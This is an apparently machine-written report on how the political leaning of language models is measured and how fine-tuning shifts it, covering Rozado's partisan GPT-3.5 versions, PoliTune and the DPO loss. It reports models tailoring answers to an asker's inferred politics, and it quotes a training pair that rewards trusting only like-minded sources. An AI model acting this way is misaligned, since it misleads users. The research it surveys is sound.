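# Fine-tuning language models to change their political leaning, and what it does to task accuracy

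## What a model's political leaning is and how training can change it

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People ask them political questions, have them draft speeches and essays, and use them to sort and summarise the news. Over many such requests, a model's output often favours one side of a political divide. Its political leaning is this systematic tendency in its answers or judgements, as scored by a stated test. The test must be stated because two tests can place the same model in different positions.

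A model's political leaning comes from its training, and further training can change it. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, used only about 1,000 example answers to move left-leaning models well to the right on some topics. Other researchers have tried to move models to the centre, often hoping that this would make them better at practical tasks such as judging whether a news article is biased. But a model's leaning may shrink while its judgement of articles stays the same or gets worse, so the experiments need to measure leaning and accuracy separately.

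### Slanted texts and leaning models

The literature uses the word "bias" for two things. One is media bias, or slant, which a text has when its wording, choice of facts or emphasis favours one side, even if the facts are correct. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two writers reporting on the same speech. One writes that it was well received but contained controversial claims, and the other that it contained controversial claims but was well received. Readers of the two reports come away with different impressions of the speech.

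Researchers need labeled texts to train or test a model that detects slant. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, describe the commonly used datasets. The website AllSides sorts news outlets into five classes from left to right. If every article is given its outlet's class, a neutral court report in a left-leaning paper is labeled left, so a later dataset labels articles individually. Two others, BASIL and BABE, label individual sentences.

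A model's political leaning can show both when it writes and when it reads. Trhlik and Stenetorp took 2,100 articles by journalists, had nine models write new articles from the journalists' own summaries, and compared each machine article with its human original. Trained classifiers estimated the probability that each text was right-wing and the probability that it was left-wing. A text's alignment score is its right-wing probability minus its left-wing probability, and the shift is the machine article's score minus the human article's score. If a human article scores −0.2 and the machine version scores −0.4, the shift is −0.2, or 0.2 to the left. Subtracting the human article's score removes the slant already present in the story. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, showed a consistent political bias on this measure.

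Trhlik and Stenetorp trained two classifiers and averaged them because one erred towards "left" and the other towards "right". They also found political bias in chat models used as classifiers. A left-leaning model, for instance, might label a centrist article "right". The Bias Tendency Index, which comes from the attempts to debias GPT-3.5, uses such mistakes to measure a model's leaning.

### Questionnaires

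The simplest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a political quiz made for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001 and has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

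The website does not publish its weights, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recovered them in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random answer sheets and fitting a linear model to the scores. Eighteen propositions count on the economic axis, 43 on the social axis and one on neither. Switching from one extreme option to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one. A few changed answers about markets can therefore look like a broad change in economic views.

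The scores often depend on forcing the model to choose an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the most compliant of the ten models picked one about three times in four. Most of the unusable answers they inspected laid out arguments for both sides. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had ordered the model to choose, so a model that would normally answer "it depends" still received a position on the map.

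They then varied the wording of the question without changing its meaning. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 map. But GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small French model, both stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under every multiple-choice paraphrase, so the direction of the lean was more stable than its size. They also removed the four answer options and asked for free text with a clear stance, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

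These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models with 300 prompt set-ups each and found that the language of the test often moved the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six chat models, all left-leaning by default, also changed their answers when the prompt hinted at the asker's politics. They moved eight times as far towards an asker on the right as towards a progressive Democrat. Using identical prompts before and after fine-tuning avoids some of these problems, but a shift of half a point on one wording is still weak evidence that the model's leaning has changed.

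Scores near zero are the hardest to interpret. A model that answers at random lands in the middle of the compass, and so does one that always picks the first option, if the experimenter averages over different orderings of the options. (Without that averaging, always picking "strongly disagree" gives a social score of about +4.4, which looks authoritarian.) The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, and its individual answers pointed left exactly as often as chance predicts. Training that only damages a model's handling of the propositions can therefore look like training that makes it moderate, which matters when interpreting questionnaire scores after training on neutral data.

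### Open answers and a judge model

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) objects to multiple-choice tests because few people use chatbots that way. Much recent work instead asks the model for ordinary prose and has another language model, the judge, score it. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4 as the judge to label each answer left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). The bias score is the average of these labels, which equals the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. If 60 answers in 100 lean left, 30 are neutral and 10 lean right, the score is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. Training that moves a model from −0.50 to +0.30 shifts its score by +0.80, and the largest possible shift is 2.

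Small changes to the judge's instructions change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same scheme but offers the judge only "left" and "right", so the judge must assign the 30 neutral answers in the example to one side or the other. The score becomes −0.80 if it labels them all left and −0.20 if it labels them all right. A model that learned to give balanced answers would score near zero only if the judge split those answers about evenly between the two labels.

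Even the direction of the scale varies. The judge in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) scores from 0 for right to 100 for left, so a positive change there is a move to the left, the reverse of the convention in Chen and colleagues. OpenAI's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, has no left or right. Its judge penalises five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
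- voicing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

This measures how much bias an answer contains, but not its direction. The standard is so strict that even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero.

The weak point of the method is the judge. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the partisan training answers and to grade the models trained on them. They checked its labels against three human annotators and two other models and found high agreement. But they also note that a tuned model may have learned stock phrases that GPT-4 labels as partisan regardless of what the answer argues. They therefore gave the tuned models the Political Compass Test as well, which is a sensible check because the questionnaire, despite its many faults, is not sensitive to prose style.

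### Matched requests from opposing sides

Another approach is to test how a model treats other people's political opinions instead of asking for its own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair might ask for a case for Democratic health policy and a case for Republican health policy. A judge model checks whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. A model would fail if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

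Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. GPT-5, used as a second judge, agreed with it on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Two models can agree and still be wrong, however. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but never engaged with the request.

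Phan and colleagues point out that a model can treat both sides equally just by hedging every political answer until it is vague, or by writing fervent propaganda for whichever side asks. They therefore score symmetry of tone and framing across paired requests separately from how much the model helps with each one. Results can vary widely between measures of equal treatment. GPT-5.5 reached 90% in their run of Anthropic's test and 38% on their own symmetry score, which used GPT-5.5 itself as the judge. A model can also get a perfect result on any test of this kind and still have a strong leaning. It might write two equally good essays on gun control but favor the same side every time someone asks for its own view.

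### Where chat models stand by default

Most chat models lean left of centre on most tests, at least by American standards. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 chat models in the winter of 2023–24. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis.

The best recent evidence comes from human ratings rather than quizzes or judge models. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues without knowing which model had written them, then compared approval on the two sides of each issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick showed smaller gaps in the same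 direction, and Grok 4.1 was about even at 0.61 and 0.60. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, however, most of the models got higher approval from the conservative side.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in long role-plays and found that seven leaned clearly left, while Grok leaned slightly right by an amount that could be due to chance. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models raise, in what order and at what length. It placed all eight of its models in the libertarian-left quadrant, though the size of the lean depended on the measure. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on Swedish parties, and its comparison with American results suggests that a country's political context influences where a model seems to stand.

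Among open models, the political lean tends to grow with size. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, found that larger models scored further into the libertarian-left quadrant in most of 14 languages, with Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian as partial exceptions. Debevc and colleagues found a similar trend, but they attribute part of it to larger models answering more consistently, since small models answer too erratically to score anywhere but the middle.

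None of this settles where a model ought to stand. Stray and colleagues note that nobody has argued that the zero point of a political quiz is neutral, and the same is true of the public's average opinion. In the experiments that follow, "debiasing" means any change to prompts or training meant to bring a measured leaning closer to zero, whether or not zero is fair.

### How training moves a leaning

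Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining the model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but is poor at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning comes next: further training on example inputs paired with the outputs the model should give. For a prompt *x* and a target answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, training adjusts the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, to reduce the loss

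loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)]

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Say the prompt asks whether the state should tax the rich more, and the example answer begins with "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 5%, that token adds 3.0 to the loss. After training has raised the probability to 50%, it adds 0.7. The extra probability has to come from somewhere, so "Yes" and "It depends" become less likely. No term in the sum refers to politics, or to how well the model does anything else. Slanted answers and cookery tips go through the same arithmetic, and because all answers draw on the same weights, an update for one question can alter the replies to many others.

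LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than training all of a model's weights. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they have about 65,500 entries between them, or 0.4% as many. Training this small number of weights can still change a model's answers substantially.

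In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of being trained on target answers. A scoring rule or a judge model gives each answer a reward, and the update makes answers with high rewards more likely. Anthropic has used this method since early 2024 to reward Claude for answers that fit chosen character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Preference training (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. This report gives the DPO formula with the experiments that compare kinds of training data.

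It is unclear which stage of training produces the usual left lean. Rozado also tested five base models and found them near the centre, which suggests that the lean comes from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, and on a sample of them the automatic scorer agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time. Rozado rightly calls the result inconclusive, since random answers to these tests also land near the centre.

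### Scoring a media bias task

In a media bias task, a model judges whether a news text is slanted, or whether it leans left, centre or right. The researcher then compares the model's labels with human ones.

| Article | Human label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slanted | slanted |
| 2 | slanted | slanted |
| 3 | slanted | slanted |
| 4 | slanted | slanted |
| 5 | slanted | slanted |
| 6 | slanted | slanted |
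| 7 | slanted | neutral |
| 8 | neutral | slanted |
| 9 | neutral | slanted |
| 10 | neutral | neutral |

The model gets seven of ten right, an accuracy of 0.70. Precision is the share of its "slanted" labels that are correct, which is six of eight, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the truly slanted articles that it flags, which is six of seven, or 0.86. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a model that flags more articles finds more of the slanted ones but also wrongly flags more of the rest. Debevc and colleagues show this trade-off in hate speech detection, a related task. On texts about Asian people, Qwen3-14B had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.48, while Gemma 3 27B had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.73.

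F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. In that comparison, Gemma's F1 is 0.68 and Qwen's is 0.55. On the ten articles, the model's F1 is 0.80, slightly below the 0.82 that a classifier would get by always answering "slanted", with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.00.

Macro F1 penalizes a classifier that always gives the most common label. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For "neutral", the model has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.40, which brings its macro F1 to 0.60. The constant classifier never answers "neutral", so it scores 0 on that label and its macro F1 is 0.41. Balanced accuracy similarly averages the recall for each label. The model's recalls of 0.86 and 0.33 average 0.60, while the constant classifier's recalls of 1 and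 0 average 0.50. With three labels (left, centre and right), a constant classifier gets a balanced accuracy of one third, so a useful result must be higher than that.

None of these figures measures the direction of a model's mistakes. If there are as many left articles as right ones, a model that mislabels every left article as "centre" and makes no other mistakes has the same macro F1 and balanced accuracy as one that mislabels every right article as "centre" instead, even though the two lean in opposite directions.

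## Versions of GPT-3.5 tuned to the left, the right and the centre

In the paper that surveyed 24 chat models, Rozado also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo into three new versions: LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, which was aimed at the political centre. Each scored roughly where Rozado intended on questionnaires. This is good evidence that a developer can choose a model's leaning cheaply, but much weaker evidence about what the centre version had learned. It provides no evidence about accuracy, because Rozado tested the three models only on questionnaires.

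### The baseline

Rozado gave each chat model each of the eleven questionnaires ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests. The average Political Compass Test scores were −3.69 (economic) and −4.19 (social), with standard deviations of 1.74 and 1.63. A model scoring zero on both axes would therefore be more than two standard deviations from the average on each.

Rozado's script put each question in a fresh conversation, with randomly chosen phrases before and after it that pushed the model to choose one of the listed options. GPT-3.5 Turbo then matched each reply to an option, agreeing with Rozado's own choice on 93% of a sample of 119 replies. When a reply fitted no option, the script repeated the question, up to ten times. A third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because the model disclaimed any political preferences.

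Results on the Nolan Test, a short quiz about economic and personal freedom, differed from those on the other questionnaires, with most of the 24 models coming out as centrists. A centrist result on that test is therefore weak evidence that training has moved a model.

The retries are another reason to distrust the near-centre scores of the five base models, which came from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On average, 42% of their replies were unusable, and this rose to 60% when the prompts dropped the closing phrases that asked for a choice and longer replies were allowed. If each try fails 42% of the time independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 6,000, so even a model that often rambles ends up with an answer recorded for nearly every question. Those answers depend on how GPT-3.5 Turbo interpreted the rambling. The base models may have no leaning, or one that this method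 cannot detect. Rozado also acknowledges that pretraining could create a leaning that appears only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

### Three sets of training text

| Version | Main published sources | Texts | Tokens | Tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million | about 220 |
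| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million | about 210 |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million | about 1,200 |

Rozado had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer political questions from the viewpoint intended for each version, and added the answers to that version's training set. The untuned model could therefore already produce arguments for either side on request, and training changed which side its answers favoured when the prompt didn't specify one.

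Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and made two passes over each set. Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *How Chatbots became Political*, an essay for the *New York Times*, that the left and right versions together cost about $2,000. Chen and colleagues shifted GPT-3.5 with 1,000 examples, and both of Rozado's sets were more than thirty times larger, so a large part of the text may have been unnecessary.

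*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes an earlier RightWingGPT that cost less than $300 to train and test. Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, an older OpenAI model, on 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers on political subjects, all curated by hand. Another model rephrased the questions to enlarge the set, which reached about 5,000 examples according to Slashdot's *Researcher builds RightWingGPT to highlight potential bias in AI systems*. Rozado tested this version on questionnaires that were not used in training, and it consistently scored as right-leaning. Using separate questionnaires matters because a model that had only memorised the answers would also score as intended on the training questionnaires. Rozado does not mention any such separation for the 2024 versions.

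On all four questionnaires that Rozado charts on two axes, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right, and DepolarizingGPT was on average closer to the middle. The other seven questionnaires gave similar results. Rozado plots the positions without printing the scores, so it is hard to compare the shifts with the 1.7 to 2.5 points by which Röttger and colleagues moved GPT-3.5 just by rewording the question. But GPT-3.5 stayed on the libertarian left under every multiple-choice wording they tried, so wording alone is unlikely to explain why RightWingGPT ended up on the right.

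It is less clear which type of training text shifted the models' political leaning, because Rozado mixed articles, book excerpts and written answers. The PoliTune experiments in the next section are relevant to this question.

### What the centre version shows

DepolarizingGPT is the version most relevant to debiasing, but its result is the hardest to interpret because different patterns of answers can produce the same score. Suppose a questionnaire has 18 economic items of equal weight. A model scores zero if it gives mildly left answers to nine and mildly right answers to the other nine, or if it gives strongly left answers to nine and strongly right answers to the rest. A model that answers at random also averages zero. Evasive replies can have the same effect, since a test with a neutral option will usually count them as neutral. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, so its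 score depends on how the software classifies each evasive reply.

Rozado argues that the base models score near zero because their left and right answers cancel out, while DepolarizingGPT does so because it is moderate on most topics. The paper's only support for the second claim is that Rozado designed the model to be moderate. An item-by-item count of the model's answers would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

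Repeated runs could also help identify a model that answers at random, since its answers will change from run to run. Rozado measures stability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a model's scores divided by their mean. The median coefficient was 6.7% for chat models and 18.3% for base models. On a scale from −10 to +10, however, this measure is misleading for a model in the centre, because its mean score is close to zero. A standard deviation of 0.4 points gives a coefficient of 10% when the mean is −4.0, but 200% when the mean is −0.2. The standard deviation alone would be more useful here.

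Alternatively, the model may follow the slant of each question. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), switching a question from one side's terms to the other's shifted the stance of ten models by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the question's premise shifted it by 1.14 points. In open-weight models, changing the terms alone reversed the model's side in 16.9% of matched pairs. Such a model could agree with the slant of each item on a questionnaire and still score near zero if the items slant equally in both directions.

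The centre that Rozado aimed for was also a particular political programme, that of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, an American think tank that McIntosh co-founded. According to the news site The Fulcrum, the institute offers "win-win-win" policies that combine progressive, modernist and traditional values. It also funded the study, and McIntosh joined discussions about what training data to collect. A model trained on this material may appear centrist because it recommends combining both sides' values, which is itself a political view that a committed progressive or conservative might reject.

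The public DepolarizingGPT website gives a left-wing, a right-wing and a depolarizing answer to every prompt. It cannot settle the matter, because visitors no longer see the centre model that Rozado tested. McIntosh reports in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT* that the depolarizing answer now comes from GPT-4o.

There are better ways to measure political leaning than questionnaires alone. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines them with three other tests: whether a model's language resembles that of Republican or Democratic members of Congress, which way its policy recommendations lean, and how warmly it writes about politicians from each side. Most chat models still leaned left. Staying in the middle on all four tests would be far more convincing evidence that the centre version is centrist than doing so on questionnaires alone.

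Rozado did not test the three versions on reasoning, factual knowledge or news classification, so fine-tuning on millions of tokens of political prose could have made GPT-3.5 better or worse at such tasks, or had no effect.

### Training towards five positions

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, tried to control political leaning more finely. They trained three small open models (Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B) in five versions each: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Centre, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. For example, a Progressive-Left model should argue for banning fossil fuels immediately, while a Left-Wing one should argue for a gradual transition.

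The researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians and placed the politicians on a left-right scale based on the bills they co-sponsored in Congress. Entry *P*ᵢⱼ of a square matrix *P* is the number of times member *i* co-sponsored a bill by member *j*. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, breaks the matrix into separate patterns. The first mostly reflects how active a member is. The second tends to separate left from right, and gives each member an ideology score from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A clustering algorithm then divided the scale into five groups, with boundaries at 0.22, 0.39, 0.64 and 0.85. Kamala Harris, who scored 0.07, falls in the Progressive-Left group.

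The training data covered four kinds of task:

- **Questions and answers:** OpenAI models rewrote the politicians' statements as first-person opinions and wrote a question for each, which gave 21,818 pairs after cleaning. Paschalides and colleagues also drew on the partisan answers that Chen and colleagues had produced.
- **Filling gaps:** The model completes sentences with missing words. There were 819 from Democratic manifestos, 718 from Republican ones and 800 centrist sentences that GPT-4o made up.
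- **Ranking:** The model sorts five statements on a topic, one from each position, by how well they fit its own politics.
- **Reading bills:** The model names the policy area of a bill and lists its subjects. The 3,264 bills came with labels from the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress.

For the ranking task, they searched for sets of statements *q*₁ to *q*₅, ordered from left to right, that maximised

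score = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ · *c*(*q*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

where *c* is the probability, according to a separate language model, that two statements contradict each other. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is −1 for neighbouring positions and |*i* − *j*| for all others. A contradiction between the two outermost positions can therefore add up to 4 points, while one between neighbours can cost up to 1. Even in the chosen sets, Conservative-Right statements contradicted Left-Wing ones slightly more (0.490 on average) than Progressive-Left ones (0.470). The two left positions were already hard to tell apart in the training data.

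Training used LoRA on a single graphics card and had two stages. The first stage trained general left, right and centre models on the questions, gap-filling sentences and bills. The second used questions and rankings to split the left and right models into two versions each.

Paschalides and colleagues argue that training a model on a mix of tasks helps it internalise an ideology and generalise better than training it on a single task. They may be right, but they never trained a model on questions and answers alone, so they didn't measure what the other three tasks added. A fair test would compare two models trained on equal amounts of data, one on all four tasks and one on questions and answers alone.

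### How well the five positions held up

The paper compares tuned models with untuned models whose prompt named the ideology to adopt. Even the prompt that named no ideology described the model as an entity "with a strong and unwavering political ideology" that should consider only its own political views. The results therefore do not show how these models answer an ordinary user.

On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the average gap between the Progressive-Left and Centre versions grew from 2.44 points with prompting to 7.38 with tuning. After tuning, the two left versions differed by only 1.03 points and the two right versions by 1.88. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the five versions effectively formed three groups on this test, left, centre and right.

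The ranking results are harder to use because there is no fixed target for the correlation between neighbouring positions, so either a rise or a fall can count as a success. Paschalides and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. They treat a higher correlation between the two right positions in Mistral as better alignment, but a lower one between the two left positions in Phi-2 as finer separation.

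The most concrete test asked each model whether it would co-sponsor 1,000 real bills. Paschalides and colleagues computed an ideology score from its choices and compared it with real politicians in the same group. Their measure is *z*, the model's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. They count a *z* between −1 and 1 as a match. Applying that rule to their published scores gives the following numbers of matches, out of three models for each position:

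| Position | Untuned, ideology named | Tuned, no ideology named | Tuned, ideology named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Left-Wing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Centre | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Right-Wing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative-Right | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 15 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

By this count, tuning did no better than a prompt. Paschalides and colleagues report 8 matches before tuning and 13 after, but they count several scores outside their own range as matches, including one of 1.318. They also write that the tuned Llama 3 overestimated how extreme the Progressive-Left is, but its score of 0.263 is well to the right of the real group's mean of 0.114, so it was too moderate.

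Compared with prompting, tuning narrowed the distance between the Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right versions of all three models on the bill test. In Llama 3, the distance fell from 0.76 to 0.53. On a questionnaire, however, tuning moved the left version further from the centre than prompting did. The bill test also has a weakness: the prompt included the sponsor's party, so a model could score as partisan by backing its own side's bills regardless of their content.

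Paschalides and colleagues did not measure task accuracy either. They used the bill-reading task only for training, but because it has correct answers, they could also have tested each model on unseen bills before and after tuning to see whether the partisan versions were less accurate.

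## Raw posts, written answers and preference pairs as training data

Rozado's training sets mixed several kinds of text, so it is unclear which of them shifted GPT-3.5's political leaning. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, varied the form of the data. They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on social media posts recast as answers to questions and on pairs of opposed answers. They also tried plain unstructured text, which did poorly at shifting a model's leaning. The other two forms did well, and the pairs produced the most coherent answers. But the pairs differed from the posts in several ways, and other experiments help separate the effects of those differences.

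### From posts to pairs

The right-leaning material came from Truth Social, a social network popular with American conservatives. The left-leaning material came from Democratic-side forums in a collection of political discussions on Reddit. Many posts on these sites are off topic or express no opinion, so the much larger Llama 3 70B graded each one from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no politics, a 1 the politics of the wrong side, a 2 that the post could express the intended ideology, and a 3 that it did so strongly. Agiza and colleagues don't give the cut-off for keeping a post, but it was presumably 2.

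Llama 3 70B then wrote an instruction that each surviving post could answer. A rant about public schools, for instance, might get the instruction "Give your opinion of public education". The answers in the resulting instruction data are therefore social media posts, often carelessly written.

To get better prose, Agiza and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer each instruction from the intended side, using the post only as a starting point. Finally, the model wrote a second answer from the opposing side, of similar length and covering similar points. Each instruction and its two answers form one preference pair.

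| Training set | Who wrote the answers | Right-leaning examples | Left-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | Social media users | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Preference pairs | Llama 3 70B | 2,800 | 2,300 |

In the paper's appendix, the prompt for the preferred answers in the right-leaning set tells Llama to support the Democratic Party, and the matching prompt for the left-leaning set is blank. This is probably a misprint, because the published sample pairs do have right-leaning answers in the preferred position.

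Agiza and colleagues trained both target models using LoRA with a rank of 16 and an alpha of 32. At this rank, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. LoRA multiplies *BA* by alpha divided by rank, here 2, before adding it to the original weights, so a higher alpha makes the change stronger. With batches of 64, one pass over the right-leaning posts takes about 141 updates and one pass over the right-leaning pairs takes 44. Reda says in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) that the job takes about a day on a laptop, although the paper's runs used an Nvidia A40, a data-centre card.

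### The preference loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed preference training (DPO) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human preferences. The older method first trains a separate reward model, *r*(*x*, *y*), to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from a frozen reference copy of itself. The best possible model under these rules has a known form:

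π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, and π_ref is the reference copy's probability for the same answer. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, and *Z*(*x*) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

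A standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the chance that someone prefers answer *y*₊ to answer *y*₋ at σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers have the same prompt, so the awkward *Z*(*x*) term cancels, and there is no need for a separate reward model. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

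One of PoliTune's right-leaning pairs asks for an analysis of President Biden's effect on the American economy and society. The preferred answer describes "devastating consequences that have harmed millions of Americans", and the rejected one describes "positive consequences that have improved the lives of millions". Before training, the model and the reference copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, then with PoliTune's β of 0.1 the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. A rise of 5 makes the whole answer about 148 times as likely, but in a 100-token answer each token's probability needs to rise by only 5% on average.

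Each pair's influence on the model's weights is proportional to σ(*r*₋ − *r*₊), which is large when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. In the example it drops from 0.50 to 0.27, so the pair's influence falls by about half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this scaling could make a model produce degenerate text.

The two answers about Biden begin with the same 17 words and first differ at "devastating" and "positive". The model gives the shared words the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the loss and the model learns only from the words that follow. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer would also train the model to produce the bland opening. Closely matched pairs help keep other differences out of the training. If the preferred answers were consistently longer or more polite than the rejected ones, the model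 would learn length or politeness along with the politics.

The formula also has a weakness, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probability changes. Changes of −5 and −15 give the same loss as +5 and −5, even though in the first case the model has become less likely to write either answer. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first train on the preferred answers alone and use the result as the reference copy. Agiza and colleagues don't mention this step, although Llama 3 70B wrote all their pairs.

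The other preference pair published in PoliTune is more worrying for accuracy. The prompt asks how the model makes sure that its sources on geopolitical history are credible. In the preferred answer, the model relies on institutions that share its values and on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the rejected answer, it cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. Many pairs like this could teach a model to trust like-minded sources, which might damage its judgement of news articles. PoliTune does not test for this.

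### Which data moved the models

Agiza and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass Test at intervals during training and used a script to convert the replies into answers to the test. They also had GPT-4 score replies to a few political prompts from 0 (very left) to 20 (very right). They report the results only as plots, so there are no exact figures to compare.

The paper describes training on unstructured text as "inefficient in achieving the desired bias". The instruction data worked much better. Truth Social posts moved both Llama and Mistral to the right on the Political Compass Test, and Reddit posts moved Llama to the left. The preference pairs also moved Llama in both directions and Mistral to the right, the only direction plotted for Mistral.

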